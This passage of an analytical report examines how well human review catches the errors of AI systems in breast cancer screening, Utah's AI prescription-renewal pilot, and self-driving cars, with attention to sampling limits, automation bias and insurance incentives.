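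In Aberdeen, De Vries, Lip and colleagues ran an AI alongside normal double reading of 10,889 women's scans (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, 2026). The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had cleared. Reviewers looked again, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. Recalling all 1,345 would have nearly quadrupled the recall rate, so without the reviewers the AI's extra flags would have been almost unusable. The three-year follow-up isn't finished, so some of the women the reviewers did not recall may still turn out to have cancer.

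In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings of 220 women's scans, some by an AI and some by colleagues, for 1,760 reviews in all. They caught 20 of 52 missed cancers and canceled 193 of 394 false alarms, but they also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found and raised 55 new false alarms. They were about twice as likely to correct a wrong reading by the AI as an equally wrong one by a colleague. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a colleague did (85.0%), because this AI raised so many false alarms.

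### Why pairing people with AI often disappoints

Experiments outside screening programs have been less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

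Agarwal and colleagues had already found something similar among radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper. Seeing an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, although seeing the patient's clinical history did. They gave the AI's opinion too little weight compared with their own, and treated it as independent evidence even though both opinions came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that it was usually better to give a case to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

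The gap could be large in other kinds of diagnosis too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a better model would not by itself have fixed the problem, which was that the doctors gained so little from a tool that already outscored them.

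These results support the premise that a human check loses its value as the AI improves. But in most of the experiments, the person decided every case after seeing the AI's answer. Screening programs do better partly because they use a rule to choose which scans get more attention, and because humans and AI make different mistakes.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared the same Google AI with human readers on 115,973 past mammograms. Counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 54%, against 44% for the first human reader. In a simulation with the AI as the second reader, the human-AI pair found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had found. An AI can therefore be better on average and still miss cancers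 that a person would find.

### Sending the uncertain cases to a person

A screening program can also use human review only where the AI is unsure. Suppose 900 of 1,000 scans are easy and 100 are hard. An AI reading all of them gets 2% of the easy scans and 30% of the hard ones wrong, for 48 errors. A doctor reading all of them gets 5% of the easy scans and 20% of the hard ones wrong, for 65 errors. If the AI reads the easy scans and the doctor reads only the hard ones, a tenth of the total, they make 38 errors. Removing the doctor because the AI is more accurate on average would add ten errors.

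Researchers have seen the same effect with an AI that was less accurate than the radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an earlier study in which the software cleared the scans most likely to be normal and referred the others to a radiologist. The combination did better than either alone.

Spain's AITIC trial tested this kind of division on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. The AI cleared the low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read the others with its help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists' work fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the researchers ran this method and ordinary double reading in parallel on the same women. No woman depended on the AI alone, so the trial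 provides little evidence of how a program would perform without that backup.

The method works only if the AI's confidence reliably predicts its mistakes. In a 2020 study, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, excluding the 19% of scans with the lowest risk scores would have missed no cancers, but excluding the lowest-scoring 53% would have missed seven. A panel of radiologists judged six of those seven to be clearly visible, so a person would probably have spotted cancers that the AI had confidently rated as low risk.

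The operator chooses that cutoff, and the workload savings depend on it. For this reason, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, does not average the savings across studies. A hospital that raises the cutoff saves on wages immediately but may not learn about the extra missed cancers for years.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the best-known experiment on it in mammography, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

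Those figures exaggerate what would happen in a clinic, because the AI was fictional and made far more errors than real systems do, and no patient's health was at stake. In another experiment, physicians did about as badly whether they thought the wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert. The problem may have more to do with how people take advice when they are unsure than with machines.

An AI's missed cancers are probably harder for a reader to correct than its false alarms. A false alarm gives the reader a marked spot to examine, but a missed cancer has no mark, so the reader has to search a scan that the AI has implicitly classified as normal. In an eye-tracking study, ten British screening readers working unaided found a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed. With the AI's prompts, they found 39%.

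Readers also get very little practice at catching these mistakes. In Kelly and colleagues' data, screening found about eight cancers per 1,000 women, and the AI missed about 9% of those. A person reading 5,000 scans a year would see three or four cancers that the AI had missed. From the other scans, the reader would mostly learn that agreeing with the AI is safe.

Deferring to a worse adviser can even be rational. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can accept the AI's answer or work the case out independently, which takes effort. The person does best by accepting when

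P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort ÷ stakes

The stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort is worth 1 and the stakes are 20, the last term is 5 percentage points, so a doctor who would be right 94% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time. In the model, the penalty for a wrong answer is the same however the person reached it. If the law punishes a wrong override more than a wrong acceptance, the doctor has a reason to defer even more.

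Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses as a way to reduce overreliance on AI among 180 people sorting distorted photographs. Paying a bonus for every correct independent answer led some participants to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. Offering it only where the AI had low confidence reduced overreliance and improved the results. A hospital could similarly give reviewers more time for scans on which the AI has low confidence, though a sorting task with small payments differs greatly from work in a radiology department.

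### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on AI may also become worse at working without it. The main clinical evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centers introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

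The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained when the researchers adjusted for other differences they had measured.

However, the study did not assign patients or periods at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, and detection may have been changing for another reason. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill this way and treats the study as an early signal.

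Even if the effect is real, patients may still be better off with the AI. In an earlier randomized trial, similar software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain more than twice as large as the loss in Poland. The lost skill would matter most when the software was down, or when it failed in a way the doctor would once have noticed. The loss would hardly show in an insurer's figures as long as the AI kept working.

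### Price's case against relying on clinicians

Nicholson Price, a University of Michigan law professor who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, doubts that most clinicians can supervise medical AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarizes his argument that regulators and hospitals both leave the last check to the clinician, who often has neither the time nor the training for it. In his view, small and underfunded hospitals depend on that check the most because they can't afford to test the software themselves.

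Price describes an AI that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. It had learned to recognize features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of illness. A doctor looking at one X-ray would have little chance of noticing this, and Price notes that explanatory tools often don't help clinicians spot flawed models.

For now he would give clinicians narrower, clearly defined jobs, with training and support. In the long run he wants regulators to test AI on the assumption that nobody competent is watching it, and experts to audit random samples of its work. He argues that such systems could bring expert care to places with few experts.

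The breast screening evidence partly counters Price's argument. Reviewers helped a good deal, but they were specialists doing one narrow task, often in pairs, with earlier scans to compare. Quick reviews could also be useful. In Aberdeen, 63% of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less, and reviewers found three of the 11 cancers that way. A family doctor with a full waiting room and an unfamiliar tool is in a much worse position, and in that case Price's argument is hard to reject.

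His random audits would have trouble detecting rare errors, though. An audit of 1,000 mammograms would contain about eight cancers that screening could find. If the AI started missing an extra 10% of them, the audit would find less than one additional miss on average.

### Failures that an average can't show

When Kelly and colleagues ran a well-tested AI silently at 12 London sites, it flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 4% to 5%. They had set its threshold using scans from 2016, and by 2023 the equipment and patients had changed. The researchers noticed the problem within about two weeks because recall rates are visible immediately, and they adjusted the AI. If it had recalled too few women instead, the change might have looked like an improvement until the missed cancers appeared.

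Equipment differs between sites as well. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* covered 498 British machines and found a range of software versions and image settings that could affect an AI's results. In Aberdeen, the AI's supplier recommended recalibrating it before the study began, but the hospital had no time. An old coding error there also kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the AI. The error did no harm because people were reading every scan.

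Clinicians may not notice even a severe failure if they see it one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how hundreds of US hospitals installed a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. People were in the loop throughout, but when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

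With 700,000 women, England's trial will measure average accuracy very precisely. But a bad software update or a wrong setting can affect every scan at a site, so the sample for such faults is only 30 sites. If none of them had such a fault, the true rate could still be nearly one site in ten over the same period. Even that figure assumes the sites fail independently, which they won't if they all run the same software.

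## Utah's AI prescription renewals: malpractice cover without a doctor

Utah plans to let an AI handle repeat prescriptions largely on its own, whereas none of the breast screening trials left a woman to the AI alone. Under a contract with the state, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors check every renewal at first and only a sample later. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance covering the AI itself.

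A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The software also checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. It then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

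### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to suspend particular rules for companies testing AI. The Office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025. The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to another 12. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in December, The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported, and the state announced the pilot in January.

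The licensing division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, as long as Doctronic keeps to the contract. It also promised not to discipline a doctor who relies on the AI and never deals with the patient, if the doctor's only role in the renewal is to be the named prescriber. A doctor's name can therefore stay on prescriptions the doctor no longer checks, which is less oversight than even a nominal review.

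Despite these two promises, the contract preserves every legal remedy an injured patient would otherwise have, so the named doctor is protected from the licensing division but can still be sued for malpractice. The contract requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources" but does not require it to carry malpractice insurance.

Federal law still applies. Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts think it needs the FDA's permission. The executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked for it. Once no clinician reviews the AI's renewals, Doctronic would find it hard to claim the FDA's exemption for software whose recommendations a clinician can review.

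### How the doctors withdraw

Published accounts of the stages differ. The table compares the signed contract with a Doctronic founder's January comments to Fortune (2026), Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (written seven months into the pilot), and Nonalgorithmic's November account.

| | Review before sending | Second stage | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
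| Signed contract | first 250 patients | next 1,000 patients, reviewed after sending | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Fortune | first 250 renewals in each drug category | none mentioned | 10% at random |
| Fierce Healthcare | all cases in the first phase | 10% of cases | random sample |
| Nonalgorithmic | first 250 requests in each drug group | next 1,000, reviewed after sending | cases the AI refers |

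At every stage, the AI is supposed to refer complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

The contract lists 192 drugs in nine categories. A requirement of 250 renewals per category, rather than 250 patients, would mean 2,250 reviews before the AI could renew all of the drugs unsupervised. The Office's director can amend the protocol in writing, which may explain the change, but the published contract contains only the weaker 250-patient requirement.

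The contract allows the pilot to move faster than it has. It was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare wrote about it. By the end of September the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals, so at most two drug groups could have reached 250.

### What 250 reviews can detect

If a fraction *p* of the AI's renewals would harm the patient, and doctors recognize every harmful renewal they review, the chance that they find none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

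| True rate of harmful renewals | Chance of seeing none in 250 | Chance of seeing none in 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.6% | almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% |

A first stage of 250 renewals would almost certainly expose an AI that harmed one patient in 50, but it would usually pass one that harmed one in 1,000. If the doctors find no harmful renewals, they can rule out a rate above about one in 84 with 95% confidence. After both stages of the signed contract, with one renewal per patient, the figure is about one in 420. (The section on rare catastrophic failures takes up the general problem.)

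The later sampling adds little at the present scale. Fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is under 67 a month, so a 5–10% sample would be three to seven renewals a month.

These figures also overstate the reviewers' effectiveness, because a doctor who checks the AI's work relies on the information the AI collected. If a blood test is missing from the file, both may make the same mistake. Jaiswal and colleagues made a similar criticism in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, which Nonalgorithmic quotes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They noted that public documents do not show that the AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

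An average over a drug group can also hide a dangerous drug. The cardiovascular group has about 40 drugs, from common cholesterol pills to flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones. Doctors could review 250 cardiovascular renewals without seeing any for flecainide.

### The policy and the small print

Doctronic's founders told Fortune that their malpractice policy ensures the AI is held to the same legal standards as a doctor, and Medical Economics (2026) reported a similar claim from company officials. But courts set those standards, not insurance policies. They haven't done so for this kind of AI, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", Michelle Mello said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

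Little else about the policy appears to be public. Doctronic has described it as the first of its kind but has not publicly named the insurer or disclosed the policy's limit, price or exclusions. Nor has it said publicly whether the insurer requires doctors to review renewals or charges more when they stop, which would be the most useful detail to know.

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, officials objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section of the terms denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, almost every patient's cap would be $200.

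The cap greatly reduces the expected loss. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 leads to a successful claim for $100,000. The expected loss per renewal is $10 without the cap, two and a half times the fee, and two cents with a $200 cap. Even if one renewal in 84 led to a claim, about the highest rate consistent with 250 clean reviews, capped claims would cost only $2.40 per renewal, plus legal expenses, compared with about $1,200 for uncapped claims.

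An insurer could not get enough evidence from 250 reviews to price uncapped claims at a few cents or dollars per renewal. It would have to rely on the known safety of the drugs, a low policy limit or the company's terms. A court might well refuse to enforce a malpractice waiver, but the patient would have to pay a lawyer to challenge it.

The Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver. For the pilot's renewals, it also proposed removing the cap on damages and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship. State of Utah slides for the medical board later listed "updates to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, but they may have been describing an earlier version of the terms.

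Even without a cap, other patients, courts and insurers would learn very little from a claim that went to arbitration, which is usually private and sets no precedent. The contract also exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic has promised to log every decision, but an injured patient might have to fight to get the log.

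### What the results show

Doctronic's best-known figure is that its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal, which is part of the contract, the figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, not from prescription renewals. In that study, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis in 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders are among the study's authors.

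In its first results, about three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that there had been no serious safety incidents and that disagreements between the AI and doctors posed at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The Office did not yet have robust evidence that patients were benefiting.

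The results for the first five months, released in May, came from Doctronic's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. One or the other agreed with the AI in 97% of cases.

That 97% is slightly biased in the AI's favor, because only renewals that failed the first review got a second one, which could change the result to a pass. A second doctor would probably have objected to some of the renewals that the first one approved.

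Doctors considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients who need their pills, but the earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about the tuned system.

The fullest figures came out in October, when the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had given the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. For most of that period, doctors must still have been involved in the renewals the AI completed, because the pilot was in its first phase. Some of the other requests presumably went to doctors, and others may have stopped at the identity check or involved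 drugs not on the list.

Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals, which were flagged for safety concerns. If those came from the fewer than 600 completed renewals, the rate was at least 2.2%, roughly consistent with the company's figure of 97% agreement. The company reports no adverse events, but the doctors' review was meant to stop renewals like these. In the final stage, doctors would review only one renewal in ten, after the prescription had reached the pharmacy, so they would see about one or two of 13 such cases.

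The state has since begun its own review, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor.

### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that each refill calls for a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients whose prescriptions are renewed without one could spend years on the wrong treatment.

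The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a doctor still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it did not address the board's objection to the later phases, since the pilot is meant to find out whether the state can do without that review.

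The Office makes a better defense in its May memorandum. Ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny, since a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization. People who stop taking their medicine because they can't get an appointment may also come to harm.

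But the memorandum also concedes that a patient's full record matters most in chronic illness. Officials rejected a rule requiring either that the AI have that record or that the patient have a free telehealth visit, because it would exclude many people who have no regular doctor. They instead recommended that Doctronic urge patients to accept one of the two and document why if they decline.

They were stricter about the riskier drugs. They proposed removing flecainide, and according to the state's slides, one drug has been removed. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, with any worrying answer sent to a doctor, and would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. In this case, the criticism led to more human review, concentrated on the drugs where a mistake would do the most harm.

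### The pilots that followed

Utah has used the same design for Legion Health's AI, which may renew some psychiatric drugs, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must refer patients who show signs of suicidality or mania. As before, the Utah Department of Commerce requires a doctor to review the first 250 requests and leaves patients' legal remedies unchanged.

In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and authorized an AI to issue first prescriptions for mild-to-moderate acne. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) said the AI would prescribe "without direct human oversight", while KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must still review every case. Both could be true if the review comes after the prescription. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reported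 that the state also brought in outside evaluators for its new round of pilots.

### Did insurance remove the doctors?

Insurance pressure probably did not prompt the plan to phase out doctors' review of AI prescription renewals in Utah. Doctronic proposed the plan to the state, arguing that routine renewals waste doctors' time and delay patients. The state made the change legal by waiving its licensing rules, without requiring insurance. No public evidence suggests that an insurer offered a lower premium for dropping the review.

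The $4 renewal fee is a more likely motive. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds of the doctor's time and leaves nothing for identity checks, software or insurance. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor. A $4 renewal that included a doctor's careful review would lose money, whatever the insurer charged.

Insurance made the plan easier to defend because people who object to an AI prescriber usually ask who will pay for its mistakes, and the company could name its malpractice insurer. That answer is much weaker if the company's terms limit the payment to $200.

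Insurance could matter more once the doctors have withdrawn. If patients file few claims, the insurer will have little reason to ask for the doctors to return. But damages caps and private arbitration discourage claims, so a low number would be poor evidence that the AI was safe.

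## Self-driving cars: premiums, claims and the blame placed on drivers

Some car insurers advertise lower prices for customers who let software drive. Since January 2026, the US insurer Lemonade has charged half its usual per-mile rate while a Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) is steering. Tesla's own insurance business also charges less to customers who use the software more.

Neither discount removes the need for a human to supervise the car. Despite its name, FSD needs a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over at any moment by braking or turning the wheel. The car industry classes it as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). In ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software* (2026), Lemonade's co-founder Shai Wininger says the discount reflects how much more safely people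 drive with the software, not how well the software drives alone.

### Half price for part of the bill

Lemonade's policy has a base charge and a per-mile charge, and the discount applies only to the per-mile charge. Grieve's *This Auto Insurer Is Offering a ‘50% Discount’ to Customers* describes a quote that an Arizona driver posted online. It had a base charge of $98.64, plus about 10 cents for each mile driven by hand and 5 cents for each mile driven by FSD.

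| Miles driven | All by hand | All with FSD | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $148.64 | $123.64 | 17% |
| 1,000 | $198.64 | $148.64 | 25% |
| 2,000 | $298.64 | $198.64 | 33% |

The driver saves a quarter of the bill over 1,000 miles, and the saving would stay below half at any mileage. Maya Prosor, Lemonade's chief business officer, told Grieve that some FSD users save 30% to 40%. Savings that large would require roughly 1,500 to 3,900 miles of FSD driving per billing period on this quote, so Prosor may have been comparing Lemonade with customers' previous insurers. Other customers reported quotes well above what they were already paying. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, dismisses the discount as marketing, comparing it to a shop that marks a $4 box of cereal at $8 and then sells it at half price.

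The discount probably won't persuade many people to buy the software. FSD costs $99 a month, and at 5 cents a mile an owner would have to drive nearly 2,000 miles a month with it to save that much. The discount is more likely to affect owners who already pay for FSD, since they save money on every extra mile they let it drive.

Tesla Insurance offers two kinds of benefit, which Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* sets out. One is a discount of up to 10% on certain coverages. The other works through the customer's Safety Score, a rating out of 100 that affects the next month's premium:

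Adjusted score = (share of miles with FSD × 100) + (share of miles by hand × ordinary score)

Suppose two customers each use FSD for 70% of their miles, and their ordinary scores of 60 and 95 rise to 88 and 98.5. The worse driver gains far more, which is reasonable if the software drives better than that person. But that person must also catch the software's mistakes, and the formula gives every FSD mile a perfect score however closely the driver was watching.

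Lemonade could in principle charge inattentive drivers more, since it receives data from the car every second. Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026) also mentions extra discounts for safe driving. But the advertised 50% discount depends only on whether FSD is on.

### What "twice as safe" compares

Lemonade justifies the 50% discount with Tesla's data, which it says shows that FSD miles are twice as safe as miles driven by hand. Tesla reports 52% fewer crashes overall, with 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer elsewhere. Wininger has said that Lemonade combines Tesla's data with its own but has not disclosed the details.

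On those figures, a flat discount is too generous for highway driving, because a customer who turns on FSD only for a highway commute gets 50% off but crashes only 14% less often.

Drivers also choose when to use the software, which can make it look safer than it is. Suppose manual driving and FSD both have one crash per million highway miles and four per million city miles. If half of manual miles are on highways, manual driving averages 2.5 crashes per million miles. If 80% of FSD miles are on highways, FSD averages 1.6. FSD then appears to cut crashes by 36% when it has no effect. Tesla's separate figures for highways address this particular problem, but drivers may still take the wheel in heavy rain or on a street they know to be awkward.

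The comparison group also matters. According to Grieve, Reuters reported that Tesla had counted its own crashes when an airbag went off but other cars' crashes when a tow truck came, which happens in milder accidents. Outside analysts estimated that cars using FSD went about three times as far between crashes as typical cars, not ten times as Tesla had claimed. A threefold improvement would more than justify a 50% discount if Lemonade's customers would otherwise drive typical cars, but they would otherwise drive the same Tesla by hand, with its modern brakes and crash warnings.

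Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and the driver together. If attentive drivers prevent half of the crashes that FSD would otherwise cause, Tesla's figures already include that benefit. The figures can justify a lower premium for supervised driving, but they don't show what would happen if the driver went to sleep.

Lemonade has a good reason to get the price right, because it pays the claims. It says it adjusts the price for software version and sensor precision. But each new version starts with no claims history, and in October Lemonade (2026) extended the policy to older Teslas running a version called FSD V14 Lite. Prosor describes the discount as a long-term investment in winning customers, so the company may be willing to offer it before there is evidence to support it. Fewer crashes will also reduce premiums by less if the cameras and sensors make each repair more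 expensive.

### Whether the driver can step in

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, is investigating whether drivers have a fair chance to supervise Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. The investigation opened in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, in which cars mostly ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. At least some of the cars stopped properly at the red light and then drove through it.

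The agency notes that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", but it is also investigating whether some maneuvers happen too suddenly for the driver to supervise. A driver stopped at a red light has little reason to keep a foot over the brake.

Another investigation concerns sun glare, fog and dust, which can blind the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. A car at 60 mph travels 88 feet a second, so a driver with one second's warning has little time to react. During those few seconds the driver supervises the car in name only, but is still legally responsible for the result.

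Tesla estimated that an update it has since developed might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to the stage that usually precedes a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

These investigations don't establish how often FSD fails, because they began with complaints and crash reports, not a count of miles. The reports are also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla may have under-reported crashes in poor visibility because of gaps in its data. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly US crashes in November, but redactions in the federal records make it hard for the public to tell whether a driver ignored the road or had no time to react.

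### Cars with nobody in the driver's seat

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with no driver. Its record is much better evidence about the effect of removing the driver, because nobody in the car is correcting the software.

Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, compared third-party liability claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers. People make these claims when someone else's car injures them or damages their property. In the first study, which Waymo (2023) announced, its cars had driven 3.8 million miles with no injury claims. They had 0.78 property claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

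*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, a larger study by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, followed in December 2024 and covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers based their human comparison on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving, according to Human Progress. They adjusted it to the zip codes where Waymo operates.

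| | Waymo claims | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The last column, which Waymo (2024) highlights, answers the objection that Waymo's cars compare well only because the average car is old. Tesla's figures need the same kind of comparison.

With only two injury claims, chance variation means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%, assuming the human figure is exact. Even a 72% reduction would be a large improvement, so the general conclusion is fairly secure for these cities and these types of claims.

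There are other reasons for caution. Both injury claims were still open when the study appeared. Waymo employees helped write it, including Tilia Gode, who runs risk and insurance at the company. Gode told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" because insurers sometimes pay for reasons other than fault. People who live in a zip code also drive outside it, so the two groups weren't on exactly the same roads. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* adds that the first study relied on possibly inaccurate estimates of how far insured people drove.

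Crash reports, which don't depend on whether anyone makes a claim, support the same conclusion. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million Waymo miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and that single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly.

Waymo passed 200 million miles without a driver in February 2026, according to Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Jang tries to work out what an insurer should charge for such cars in a city where they have never driven. The standard method mixes a city's own record with the average for all cities:

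Estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × average

Z, the credibility of the city's own record, rises toward 1 as the miles accumulate. Using 648 reported Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, Jang found values between 0.12 and 0.46 for the four cities, so even Waymo's record is small by an insurer's standards once it is split by city. If a city had four crashes per million miles and the average was six, an insurer would estimate between 5.1 and 5.8 crashes per million miles, depending on Z.

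Splitting it by software version makes it thinner still. Human drivers as a group change slowly, whereas a software release can change every car in the fleet overnight, and Jang treats each release as a separate risk. The crashes that matter most are also too rare to appear in these figures. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been expected to cause about 0.3 deaths over the distance in Di Lillo and colleagues' study. (The section on rare catastrophic failures explains what this does to premiums.)

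Waymo would have dropped its drivers even if insurance had cost the same without them. If a property claim costs $6,000 and an injury claim $30,000, the human drivers in the larger study would cost about 5 cents a mile in claims and Waymo's cars about half a cent. A taxi driver who earns $20 an hour and averages 15 mph costs $1.33 a mile in wages, about 30 times the saving on claims. Waymo still employs people who can advise a car remotely when its software can't resolve a situation, but each can serve many cars.

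### The safety driver in Tempe

Before a company runs its cars without drivers, it usually pays safety drivers to sit behind the wheel and watch. On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking down shortly before the impact.

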